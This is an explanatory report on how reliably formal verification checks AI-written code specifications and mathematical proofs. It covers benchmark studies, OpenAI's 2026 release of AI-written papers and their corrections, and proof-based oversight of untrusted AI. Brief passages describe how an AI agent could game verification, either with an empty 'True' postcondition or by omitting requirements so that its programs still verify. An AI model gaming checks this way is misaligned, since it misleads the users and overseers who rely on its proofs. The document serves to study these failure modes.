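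Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, illustrate these faults with a simple request to return any integer *y* larger than a given integer *x*. For each of the inputs −1, 0 and 1, they tried two correct outputs, *x* + 1 and *x* + 2, and two incorrect ones, *x* and *x* − 1.

| Precondition | Postcondition | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs rejected | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
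| None | *y* > *x* (correct) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| None | *y* ≥ *x* (too weak) | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| None | *y* = *x* + 1 (too strong) | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| None | False (contradictory) | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| *x* > 0 | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| False | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

Any program satisfies the specification in the last row, because the specification covers no inputs. It still gets full marks for its treatment of outputs, so a test of the postcondition alone would miss the problem.

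### Compiling a specification and showing that a program can meet it

Five checks can expose these faults, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest.

| Check | Formal or informal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the specification | Formal | Any well-formed specification of the wrong thing |
| Prove that some program can meet it | Formal | Weakness |
| Try known good and bad programs or outputs | Formal if a proof settles each case, but people or models choose the cases | Faults that none of the cases trigger |
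| Prove it equivalent to a reference | Formal | Mistakes in the reference |
| Compare it with the request | Informal | Whatever the reader overlooks |

Compiling a specification catches errors of syntax and type. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for Lean tasks from two existing collections, 189 from VERINA and 161 from CLEVER, using four procedures. Between 85% and 96% of attempts compiled on the VERINA tasks, and between 69% and 90% on the CLEVER tasks. The researchers warn that an AI agent can cheat a test that relies on type-checking, because a condition can be well typed and still express the wrong relation. The simplest cheat is the postcondition `True`, which every output satisfies. The warning follows from what type-checking is, and the study did not catch a model cheating deliberately. But rewarding a model for specifications that compile would push the model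 towards empty ones like this. The researchers' own tests of outputs could not score `True`, because the evaluation returned no result for it.

The next step is to show that some program can meet the specification. For the sorting specification, a programmer could write a simple sort in Lean and prove that it satisfies both conditions. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) made this check for the 400 tasks in their collection, VeriCodeBench, by writing a reference program for each and running it through the verifier.

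One model-written specification in their study shows why the precaution matters. The C program had to add the number stored at address *b* to the number stored at address *a*. The specification required the number at *a* to become the sum and the number at *b* to stay the same, but it also allowed *a* and *b* to be the same address. If that address held 5, it would have to hold both 10 and 5 afterwards. The verifier proved four of its five goals and ran out of time on the fifth, which did not reveal whether the program, the specification or the solver was at fault. Trying to show that the specification allows some output for every permitted input would have exposed the contradiction.

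### Known good and bad outputs

A specification that some program can meet may still be too weak, like the sorting specification that permits an empty list. Yang and colleagues tested for this with a method called *COINS*. Six models, the newest from late 2025, wrote specifications in the proof assistant Rocq for all 164 HumanEval tasks. A model then tried to prove that each specification accepted known correct outputs, about 756 per task on average, and Rocq checked the proofs. The researchers also tried ten wrong outputs per task, obtained by making small changes to correct programs.

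Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote specifications that passed for 46 tasks (28.05%), GPT-5 for 25, Claude 4.5 Opus for 24, and DeepSeek-V3.1 for only 2 (1.22%). Many specifications failed at the first step, compilation. Only 13 of DeepSeek-V3.1's compiled, compared with 128 of Gemini's.

These scores probably understate the quality of the specifications, because a proof can fail either when the specification rejects a correct output or when the model cannot find the proof. The researchers had also written specifications for all 164 tasks themselves and had experts review them. The same prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved that these accepted all the correct outputs for only 50 tasks, or 30.49%. Gemini's own specifications scored 28.05%, which was therefore close to the highest score that good specifications could have received.

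The six models produced 107 specifications that accepted every correct output, and all 107 also passed the second test, which used wrong outputs. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications that pass all the correct cases are usually precise enough. However, the prover first judged informally whether a specification accepted a wrong output, and tried to prove that it did only if it thought so. A weak specification would pass if that judgement was mistaken or the proof was too hard.

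Nair and colleagues' tests of outputs had a more basic problem and don't give a usable error rate for GPT-5.6 Sol's specifications. Of 756 attempts on VERINA tasks, 185 passed, 469 failed and 102 gave no usable result. But 357 of the failures were errors in the evaluation software, and the other 112 did not provide enough evidence to show that the specification was wrong. In one case, a specification for removing duplicates clearly forbade the output [2, 2, 5], yet it scored zero for rejecting bad outputs because Lean could not evaluate the condition automatically.

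### Good and bad programs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, used entire programs as test cases. They took 500 programming-contest problems and 1,403 human-written C programs for them, 500 correct and 903 wrong. A model received a problem and one program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification in ACSL, a specification language for C. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against the specification. If the specification is faithful to the problem, a wrong program should fail this check.

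| Model writing the specification | Correct programs verified | Wrong programs verified | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 (25.2%) | 33 of 903 (3.7%) | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 of 500 (15.6%) | 69 of 903 (7.6%) | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 (14.6%) | 83 of 903 (9.2%) | 1.6 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio. With the two weaker models, a successful formal verification was barely evidence that the program was correct. The wrong programs passed because they met faulty specifications, and nothing suggests that Frama-C made a mistake. The researchers sorted the specifications by running the programs on test cases. They classified 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 faulty specifications as misled, meaning that they followed the program's wrong behaviour, and six as too weak. This split is approximate because the classification agreed only moderately with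 human analysis.

A specification written from a program's code can repeat the code's mistakes. One problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond that starts as a single cell and grows by one layer at a time. The correct program returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it used the same formula as the postcondition, and verification succeeded at once. When it was also given the problem, it defined the number of cells layer by layer, and the verifier could not prove that the formula always gives the same number. The second specification is closer to what the problem asks for. If the programmer had typed *n* + 1 instead of *n* − 1, a postcondition copied from the code would still have passed, although the program would return 13 for the second diamond, which has 5 cells.

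GPT-5.5 got 183 of the 500 correct programs verified when it had only the code and 126 when it also had the problem description. A higher pass rate can therefore mean that the specifications capture less of what the user wanted.

The low pass rate for wrong programs with GPT-5.5 is also less reassuring because the verifier accepted few programs of any kind. For programs with nested loops, it accepted 5 of 172 correct ones and none of 307 wrong ones. For programs with no branches or loops, where proofs are easier, it accepted 31 of 48 correct ones and 9 of 72 wrong ones (12.5%). Better provers would verify more of the correct programs, but without better specifications they would probably verify more of the wrong ones too.

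Wang and colleagues compared this formal method with *HoarePrompt*, an informal one in which a model reasons through a program in ordinary language and decides whether it does what the problem asks. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt accepted 175 of 200 correct programs and 23 of 357 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 13.6. The formal method passed only 3.7% of wrong programs. The paper lists its false positive rate as 74%, but that is the share of wrong programs for which GPT-5.5 failed to write a specification classified as correct. Based on the 3.7% figure, a pass from HoarePrompt was still about twice as strong evidence of correctness as a pass from the formal method, and HoarePrompt rejected far fewer correct programs. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning for writing specifications, so these results may not hold for newer or more careful systems.

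### Comparing a specification with a reference

If a trusted specification already exists, a prover can try to show that the new one is equivalent by deriving each from the other. A successful proof is conclusive, but such proofs are rare. Yang and colleagues had one candidate specification from the models and one from the experts for each of 29 tasks, and proved the two equivalent for nine. For three more tasks, they proved only one direction but concluded from reading the specifications that they were equivalent. Nair and colleagues' search succeeded in only about seven of 1,255 comparisons.

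The reference can also be wrong. CLEVER's reference for the area of a triangle with base *a* and height *h* has a misplaced condition, so it constrains the result only when *a* is zero. Nair and colleagues point out that it would accept an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3.

The study's example of an inconclusive search seems to have a similar fault, which the study doesn't mention. For the task of adding *x* and *y*, GPT-5.6 Sol's specification requires the program to return *x* + *y*. The CLEVER reference, as printed in the study, requires only that there is some number *r* such that, if the program returns *r*, then *r* − *x* − *y* = 0. Choosing *r* = *x* + *y* makes this true whatever the program does, so every program meets the reference, even though it compiles, as does the reference in the previous example. The search for an equivalence proof therefore could not have succeeded,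 and the model's specification was the better of the two.

A reference also helps find omissions. For each VeriCodeBench task, Qian and colleagues listed the separate obligations that a complete specification should contain, and used a solver to test whether the model's specification implied each one. For preconditions, they tested the reverse implication, so that a model would not get credit for assuming more than the task allowed. They then had four models write a specification and a program that met it, in C, Java, Rust and Python.

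On average, 71% of the programs passed verification, but only 44% both passed and had a specification that covered every obligation. About 38% of the verified programs were therefore checked against an incomplete specification. In Rust, 91 of Kimi-K2.7-Code's 100 programs passed, but only 57 of those had a complete specification. In one Python task, the function had to return *x* if a flag was true and *y* otherwise. The model specified only the first case, so a program that always returned *x* would have passed.

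Repairing failed proofs did little to make the specifications complete. When DeepSeek V3.2 used the verifier's error messages to repair its C programs, the number verified rose from 34 to 60, but the number that were also fully specified rose only from 8 to 11. When models had to list the requirements first, average coverage rose from 72% to 78%, but the share of programs verified fell from 71% to 66%. Fuller specifications tend to be harder to prove, so a system rewarded only for verified programs has an incentive to omit requirements.

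The coverage test could also miss an extra precondition that limited the program to small inputs, because the published formula lets the solver choose any of the model's clauses when it tests an obligation. The solver may miss some implications, which would make coverage look too low.

Other benchmarks give one score for the whole process. In CLEVER, a model must write a specification, a program and the proofs that connect them to each other and to a hidden reference. Yang and colleagues put the success rate at 0.621%, or one task in 161. With so few successes, the score can't show whether models fail at the specification, the program or the proof. *VeriBench* (Miranda and colleagues, 2026), another end-to-end test in Lean, has a theorem-proving variant that can measure that stage separately, but a good score on it would not establish that a model can write the right specification.

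### Comparing a specification with the request

Somebody wrote the reference from their reading of the request, so a formal comparison with it still depends on an informal comparison between the reference and the request. A new program usually has no reference, so a person or model has to compare the specification with the request directly.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, describe VeriGen-C, a system in which a model breaks a verified program's specification into clauses and compares them with the request. The system rejects specifications that are nearly empty, inconsistent with the request or unclear. It succeeded on 44.5%, 80.0% and 58.7% of the tasks in three collections, compared with 5.5%, 44.3% and 6.5% for a simpler method. These rates show how often programs passed both verification and the comparison with the request, not how many of the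 accepted specifications were complete. To pass the comparison, a specification only has to retain some substantial part of the request, so a sorting specification that required only ascending order might well qualify.

Auditors with a stricter standard approved only 56% of the specifications that a model had written for itself in SWE-Proof. Their errors, or those of any other reader, limit how much a proof can establish. In VeriCodeBench, about 62% of the verified programs had complete specifications, which is odds of 1.62. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of complete specifications and 20% of incomplete ones. After the reviewer's approval,

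> odds that the specification is complete = 1.62 × 0.90/0.20 = 7.3

or a probability of 88%. Replacing the verifier with a perfect one would not change this figure, but halving the reviewer's false acceptance rate would raise it to 94%. A program with an incomplete specification may still do everything the user wanted, of course, but in that case the proof is not what establishes it.

### Would a restricted language solve the problem?

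Users might be able to confirm the specification themselves if it were written in a restricted language that reads like English but has an exact formal meaning. Wang, Sun and colleagues mention FRET, a framework for writing requirements in controlled natural language, and Councilman and colleagues had a similar aim when they asked users to confirm a readable formal query. A program with fixed rules can translate each sentence of a restricted language into logic, which avoids the errors a model might make in interpreting it. Users also don't have to learn Lean or ACSL.

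But a user may still confirm an incomplete specification. "The output shall be in ascending order" is unambiguous and true of every correct sorting program, so a user will probably agree with it. Nothing in the sentence draws attention to the missing requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. Exact wording helps with misunderstandings, but many of the faults in VeriCodeBench were omissions.

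Users would benefit from seeing what a specification permits as well as its wording. A solver could search for an input with two permitted outputs. For the weak sorting specification, it might report that [2, 1] can become either [1, 2] or an empty list, and the user would see the mistake. For the full specification, a prover could show that no input has two permitted outputs, so the specification cannot allow a wrong answer alongside the right one. But some requests, such as the one for any larger integer, have many acceptable answers, and the user then has to judge whether each example is acceptable.

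A restricted language would therefore make the final comparison easier, but the comparison would still be informal, and researchers would need to measure its error rate. They could remove parts of correct specifications and count how many of the incomplete versions users confirm as correct.

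## What each kind of check caught in AI proofs published in 2026

Most of the error rates so far come from collections that researchers assembled for testing. In 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written proofs of previously unproved results, and the corrections that followed give some idea of which checks find mistakes in real use.

### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families. A family may include a main result with its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports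 that OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three was about Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, a topic in algebraic geometry. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and updating a citation. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that mistakes in several of the amended papers had invalidated their results, but she doesn't say which papers.

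Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch he was not surprised that one error had spread to several manuscripts. A paper written in prose can cite a theorem from another paper without any sign that the theorem's proof is wrong, whereas in Lean the theorem would need a checked proof or would show up as an assumption.

### Who found the errors

Accounts of who found the sign error differ. OpenAI said it discovered the problems during an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae, relaying Scientific American, credits outside experts. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI and the outside experts noticed the error on the same day. OpenAI knows best what its own staff did, but it has an interest in having found the error first. An internal audit could involve people, AI models or an attempt to write the proof in Lean, so even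 OpenAI's account doesn't show which kind of check found the error.

The reports in Fakti and Mint don't mention whether any of the 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts had a Lean proof. It seems unlikely that the three withdrawn ones did, because a Lean proof of the main theorem would have shown that the theorem was true despite the sign error, giving OpenAI good reason to repair the manuscript instead of withdrawing it. The 14 revised manuscripts are harder to judge, because a faulty written proof can accompany a valid Lean proof that uses a different argument, as the Navier–Stokes comparison suggests. If OpenAI corrected the statement of a theorem that already had a Lean proof, the formal statement may have been wrong too.

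OpenAI has promised to add Lean proofs and corrections as it produces them. It keeps earlier versions public (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*), so anyone can compare a revised manuscript with the original.

This record probably understates what Lean catches. When a proof fails in Lean before publication, its author can repair or drop it, and outsiders never learn of the error. Mistakes that readers find after publication are much more visible.

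*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI referee called OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, on subjects including planar unit distances and the Kakeya problem in four dimensions. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision.

OSVerify also found a major error in an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro had drafted the proof, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had reviewed it without catching the error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof again. The drafter and the reviewers that missed these errors were all OpenAI systems, so they may tend to miss the same things, as model judges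 often do. Because these case studies were selected, they show that OSVerify can find errors other reviewers miss, but not how many it misses itself or how often it reports an error where there is none.

An AI model's objection also needs confirmation before it counts as finding an error. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October release, it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination", but she doesn't report that an expert agreed.

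### Why the counts give no error rate

Of 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three (0.4%), and 17 (2.4%) were withdrawn or revised. OSVerify found mistakes in all eleven preprints it examined. These rates differ so much partly because OpenAI withdrew papers whose results had failed, while OSVerify also counted repairable mistakes.

The amount of scrutiny also varied. The withdrawals and revisions reflect what somebody found within about a day, and some of the manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long, so a manuscript with no reported error may have had no careful reader. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and thought only seven were relevant. Readers are likely to check only the results that interest them.

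OpenAI also selected what it published. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote wrong proofs for the other 3,700. If OpenAI's internal checks passed all the right proofs and 2% of the wrong ones, 74 of the 374 published proofs, or about 20%, would be wrong. Choosing significant results could raise that share, because a wrong proof can reach a startling conclusion more easily than a right one. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. He expects most of the published results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones.

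Comparing the error rates of results with and without Lean proofs would not show how much Lean helps, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. A result is easier to formalise if Lean's library already contains the background, and a wrong proof cannot pass Lean's check until somebody repairs it. Suppose 35 of 700 results are wrong and formalisation corrects none of them. If the 300 results with Lean proofs are all correct, the 35 wrong ones are among the other 400, so the error rates are zero and almost 9%.

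Counting in different units also causes confusion. Information Age reports that OpenAI claimed Lean proofs for 300 main results. If those are 42% of the total, there are about 714 main results, close to the number of manuscripts and nearly twice the 372 families. Dividing 300 by 372 would wrongly suggest that 81% of the families had been formalised. The sign error could count as one error or as three failed manuscripts.

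A family can also be only partly formalised. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 families on prominent problems. It lists 19 as having a Lean proof of the headline result and five more as having one only for a companion result. For the Mahler conjecture, it lists a Lean proof of the symmetric version but not of the general one. Xie did not compile any of the Lean code, and OpenAI's catalogue marks its review status as "unchecked".

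### A random audit

An audit could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of results with the same care. It should use the manuscripts as they stood on 6 October, because OpenAI has corrected errors since then.

1. List every main result once, including those in the withdrawn manuscripts.
2. Separate the results that had Lean proofs from those that did not, and draw 100 at random from each group.
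3. Decide before reading what counts as an error. Unproved theorems, repairable gaps and formal statements that differ from the intended claim need separate counts.
4. Have two specialists examine each result independently. They may use AI referees, but must confirm any error that a model reports.
5. Plant errors in some additional proofs to estimate how many errors the specialists miss.

Suppose the specialists find that the main result fails in 2 of the 100 cases with Lean proofs, because the formal statements are wrong, and in 12 of the 100 without. Since 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, the estimated error rate for the whole release is

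> 0.42 × 2% + 0.58 × 12% = 7.8%

with a margin of about four percentage points either way. If the specialists had found only 80% of comparable planted errors, the estimate would rise to 7.8/0.8, or about 10%. The margin would be wider if several results in the sample shared an argument, since one mistake could then invalidate them all. The auditors should also report how many results they could not decide, because a proof that nobody can follow has not passed.

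The main obstacle is the expert time required. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts needed more than 1,000 hours for university-course proofs, and research papers would take far longer. A smaller audit would still help. By the rule of three, finding no failures among 30 randomly chosen results would put the failure rate below about 10%, assuming the experts miss very little.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains statements from 50 papers, which people translated into Lean and reviewed by hand. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes in all 50 and checked the models' findings themselves. Eleven formal statements were wrong (22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 35%). In seven other cases, the original Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, so its theorem was false as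 written.

All 50 statements received the same scrutiny, so 22% is an error rate after human review, at least for mistakes these models can find. By comparison, the FormalConjectures repository has merged 511 corrections to its 3,604 formal statements, or about 14%, but we can't treat that as an error rate without knowing how many of the statements have been carefully checked.

### The unit-distance disproof of May 2026

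Mathematicians first accepted OpenAI's earlier disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős because experts had read the proof. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for any positive ε, at most *n*^(1+ε) pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart once *n* is large enough. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an unreleased model had disproved this.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain the construction. It starts with a lattice, a regular arrangement of points, in a space with *f* complex coordinates, and keeps the points in a bounded region. It also needs a large set of shifts that move a point by exactly one unit in every coordinate. Keeping only one complex coordinate of each point turns the lattice points into points in the plane, and whenever a shift takes one point to another, the two are one unit apart. Suppose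 that there are at most *A*ᶠ points and, leaving aside a factor of two, at least *B*ᶠ such pairs. Then

> number of pairs ≥ (number of points)^(log *B* / log *A*)

The exponent is above 1 if *B* is larger than *A*. The conjecture is therefore false if *f* can grow without limit while *A* and *B* stay fixed, with *B* larger. The lattices that make this possible come from number fields, which are number systems that extend the rational numbers.

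OpenAI privately asked Daniel Litt, Will Sawin, Timothy Gowers and several other mathematicians to verify the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Nine mathematicians, including these three, then published a shorter version that they describe as human-verified. Their version appeared the same month, but it is unclear how long they spent on the original. The model produced the original proof's mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex to improve the exposition.

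*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later formal proof with 14,831 lines of Lean and mentions another, by the system Aleph Prover, with about 33,000. Both assume the same two older theorems, which the proof needs to obtain suitable number fields, so Lean's kernel checked the new argument but not these theorems. The *Beyond the Library* researchers compared their formal versions of the theorems with the published sources by hand. Having two Lean proofs adds no evidence that the theorems are true, because both proofs assume them.

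One of the eleven preprints in which OSVerify found a mistake was also about planar unit distances, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* does not say whether it was the May manuscript. If it was, the mistake did not affect the main conclusion, which the nine mathematicians' own proof also supports.

### What experts added that Lean does not check

The nine mathematicians improved the argument while checking it. The model's proof controlled the behaviour of many prime numbers at once, and Sawin realised that one prime was enough. The mathematicians' version gives an explicit exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Sawin later raised the exponent to 1.014114. Lean can confirm a proof with either exponent, but confirming the weaker result does not involve searching for a better one.

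Alon and colleagues also worked out which ideas were new. They trace crucial parts of the argument to earlier mathematicians, including Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and note that stronger versions of the required sequences of number fields were already in the literature. One new idea was to use number fields of ever-increasing degree for this problem. Lean does not check whether a proof credits earlier work. Xie lists "rediscovery without citation" as a recurring pattern in the October release, although AI models did the initial literature comparison and Xie treats the survey's judgements of novelty as provisional. The mathematician Hector Pasten thought that the October papers he had looked at cited other people's work better than before.

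Judging significance takes similar knowledge. Buzzard considered only seven of 30 manuscripts relevant, a judgment separate from whether they were correct. Some mathematicians suspected that the model had chosen certain questions itself, because they were so specific or ran against what experts believed. The kernel checks an answer to such a question in the same way as an answer to a famous conjecture, so its result doesn't measure significance.

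Even a correct and important proof may be unreadable. One of Lee's colleagues tried to read the paper on a favourite problem of his and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Buzzard said at the Royal Society in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job, according to Hindustan Times.

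Xie had a model read each of the 38 families and identify lemmas and constructions that might be useful elsewhere. One lemma, from a paper on the limits of simple circuits, led to a claimed result about circuits of every fixed depth, which Xie plans to prove in a separate paper. If the original lemma is wrong, the new result may fail too, so anyone building on the release first needs to check the parts they intend to use.

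## What role to expect for formal verification

Kleppmann argues that AI will make formal verification mainstream. For most systems, he says, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would eliminate them. He thinks AI will change this by making proofs cheaper and by writing so much code that he would rather have a proof than review the code. Hallucinations in a proof don't matter, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

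*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) also argues that the labour of writing proofs, more than any limit of the theory, keeps verified software out of everyday engineering. Investors seem to agree. Inc. Russia reports that &Truth, a start-up that aims to verify code in any programming language, has raised $70 million, and that its competitor Harmonic has raised $295 million.

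### Will cheaper proofs be enough?

Kleppmann's comparison can be expanded into an inequality. Verification is worth its cost if

> *L* > *S* + *P* + *M*

where *L* is the expected loss from the bugs that a proof would prevent, *S* is the cost of writing and reviewing the specification, *P* is the cost of the proof, and *M* is the cost of keeping both up to date as the program changes.

Suppose *L* is $50,000, *S* is $20,000, *P* is $500,000 and *M* is negligible. If AI reduces the cost of the proof to $5,000, verification becomes worthwhile. But if the specification costs $60,000, verification would not be worthwhile even if the proof were free. Kleppmann is right that writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand, but once proofs are cheap, the specification is worth writing only if it costs less than the bugs would.

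He also points out that users often bear the cost of bugs. If only $5,000 of the $50,000 loss falls on the developer, the developer has no financial reason to spend $25,000 on verification, even though it would save money overall.

Updating proofs after changes has been a large part of the work of formal verification. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls that when the seL4 team added one feature to their verified operating-system kernel, redoing the proofs took about a person-year. Donaldson worked on formal methods for twelve years, then turned to fuzzing because it found real bugs in very large programs. He now sees growing evidence that language models can repair proofs after a change, which would reduce *M* as well as *P*.

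He is less sure that AI will help much with verifiers that rely on automatic solvers. Renaming a variable can make such a verifier fail on a program it previously accepted, and engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that this fragility delayed deployments. An AI agent could keep adjusting the annotations until the proof succeeds again, but it can't reduce the number of states a program can be in.

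AI systems also can't yet write every proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects adapted from real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had to write the functions and prove that they met the specifications. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. On the unsolved projects, agents tended to prove specifications one at a time instead of building reusable lemmas, and some of their changes to the code broke existing proofs. The results date from August 2026, so newer models may do better.

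Formal verification faces obstacles besides cost. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that older languages such as COBOL may lack the exact mathematical definitions that a proof needs, and that developers may not adopt verified code even when it exists. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a project that now runs thousands of proofs in routine testing, but the foundation does not expect the library to be fully verified soon.

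### 132,800 hours against 17

Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated how long people would have needed to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper. He started from a 2005 rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a 40-hour week, then supposed that a page of research takes 20 times as long:

> 40 hours × 20 × 166 pages = 132,800 person-hours

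OpenAI reported that the Lean formalisation took 17 hours. Cook concluded that the cost had fallen by four orders of magnitude.

The ratio of about 7,800 compares human labour with elapsed time, not with the agents' total labour. OpenAI doesn't say how many agents worked on the formalisation, but about 10,000 had worked at once to find the proof. If the same number spent 17 hours formalising it, they used 170,000 agent-hours, which is more than Cook's estimate for people. If there were only 100 agents, they used 1,700 agent-hours.

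An agent-hour may cost far less than an hour of a mathematician's time, so it makes more sense to compare costs than hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", with no separate figure for the formalisation. One of Cook's readers guessed that the formalisation used $1 million to $2 million of computing, but gave no source. At $100 an hour, Cook's 132,800 hours would cost about $13 million. If the reader's guess is right, the cost fell by a factor of about 7 to 13.

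Cook's estimate for people is also very uncertain. If a research page takes five times as long as a textbook page, instead of 20 times, the total falls to 33,200 hours. The rule of thumb is older than Lean and its library, which would save people work today. Cook was estimating the time needed to formalise the whole paper faithfully. OpenAI's Lean proof, which took 17 hours, proves the theorem but departs from the paper in at least two estimates, so it is not a faithful formalisation of the whole paper.

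Other examples suggest a large fall in cost. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging service Signal in half a day for less than $500, while a similar task had previously taken three specialists five months. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about transaction fees that took four person-weeks in July 2025. The company thinks AI agents could now do more than 95% of that work, though it has not reported repeating it.

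Specifications are also getting cheaper and quicker to produce. *Specula* (2026) reports that modeling and checking a system, including writing the specifications, took a median of $57 and 3.7 hours across 48 systems. *SpecAgent* (2026) compares its average of 28 minutes per program with the five months people spent specifying and verifying one parser, but the programs differ, so the comparison doesn't measure the time saved.

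These figures mostly cover what it takes to produce formal text. Generative AI has not by itself changed what it takes to trust a proof, as *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) acknowledges, even though it argues that machine verification is now essential to productivity. *EconCSLib* (2026) illustrates the difference between producing formal text and trusting it. By July 2026 the project had formalised 20 papers on economics and computation in full and four in part, using 986,391 lines of Lean. People had hardly used its dashboard for checking that the formal statements match the papers. Even the project's author, who had co-written 14 of the papers, had not finished the comparison.

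### Do formal proofs make proof grading unnecessary?

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that nobody will need to grade written proofs if AI systems can formalise them. Somebody translates the theorem into a formal statement, an AI agent finds a proof, and Lean checks it. A human or model judge then only has to decide whether the formal statement is the intended one. Miranda therefore thinks that QEDBENCH, which tests graders on university proofs, measures a skill that people will soon not need. He prefers VeriBench, a benchmark he helped create.

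His argument works for a reader who already has a formal proof and only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But about 58% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof. Even a mediocre grader can help decide which written proofs to formalise first. The grader in the earlier example accepted about 221 of 1,000 proofs, including 90 of the 100 correct ones. Formalising only those 221 would avoid 78% of the attempts but would miss ten correct proofs.

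Readers also want more from a proof than the truth of its theorem. In *Discussion*, Buzzard (2025) started a debate among Lean users about the mathematician Emily Riehl's proposal that AI-written mathematics should count as proved only once it has been formally verified. Terence Tao pointed out that people looking for a proof gain insights from failed attempts and from comparisons with earlier work, and that some of these insights appear in the written version. A machine's proof may be correct without conveying any such insights.

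Riehl deliberately set a higher standard for AI systems than for people. She thinks human proofs are more reliable than their text suggests, because somebody can often supply a missing argument and the theorem is often true even when the proof contains a mistake. Timothy Chow objected that many proofs are partly human and partly machine-made. He also expected the higher standard to encourage mathematicians to hide their use of AI, because those who admitted it might have to spend months working with a proof assistant. His second objection becomes weaker as AI makes formalisation easier.

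Tao suggested a compromise in which authors formalise only the most intricate part of an argument and take the lemmas it needs from the existing literature. The Lean proofs of the unit-distance result work this way, assuming two older theorems. Under this compromise, somebody still has to judge the rest of the proof by reading it, so better graders would remain useful.

### Auditing AI systems that people do not trust

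Some researchers hope to use formal proofs to supervise AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Von Hippel calls this *scalable formal oversight* in *Proofs, Not Prayers*. In one version, an AI system works in isolation on a task such as building an app, and must prove that the app has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. A theorem prover checks the proof, so the user doesn't have to trust the AI system's assurances. Von Hippel, whose company works on autoformalisation, admits that the approach covers only what people can state and prove. It would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, and it costs more than having no safety system.

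Miranda (2026) makes a similar case in *Asking the Right Question*. A person reads the short statement while a machine checks the long proof. He thinks people could in principle express mathematically most of what they care about, even love. But they would still have to agree on a definition, and no theorem prover could check whether it captured what they meant.

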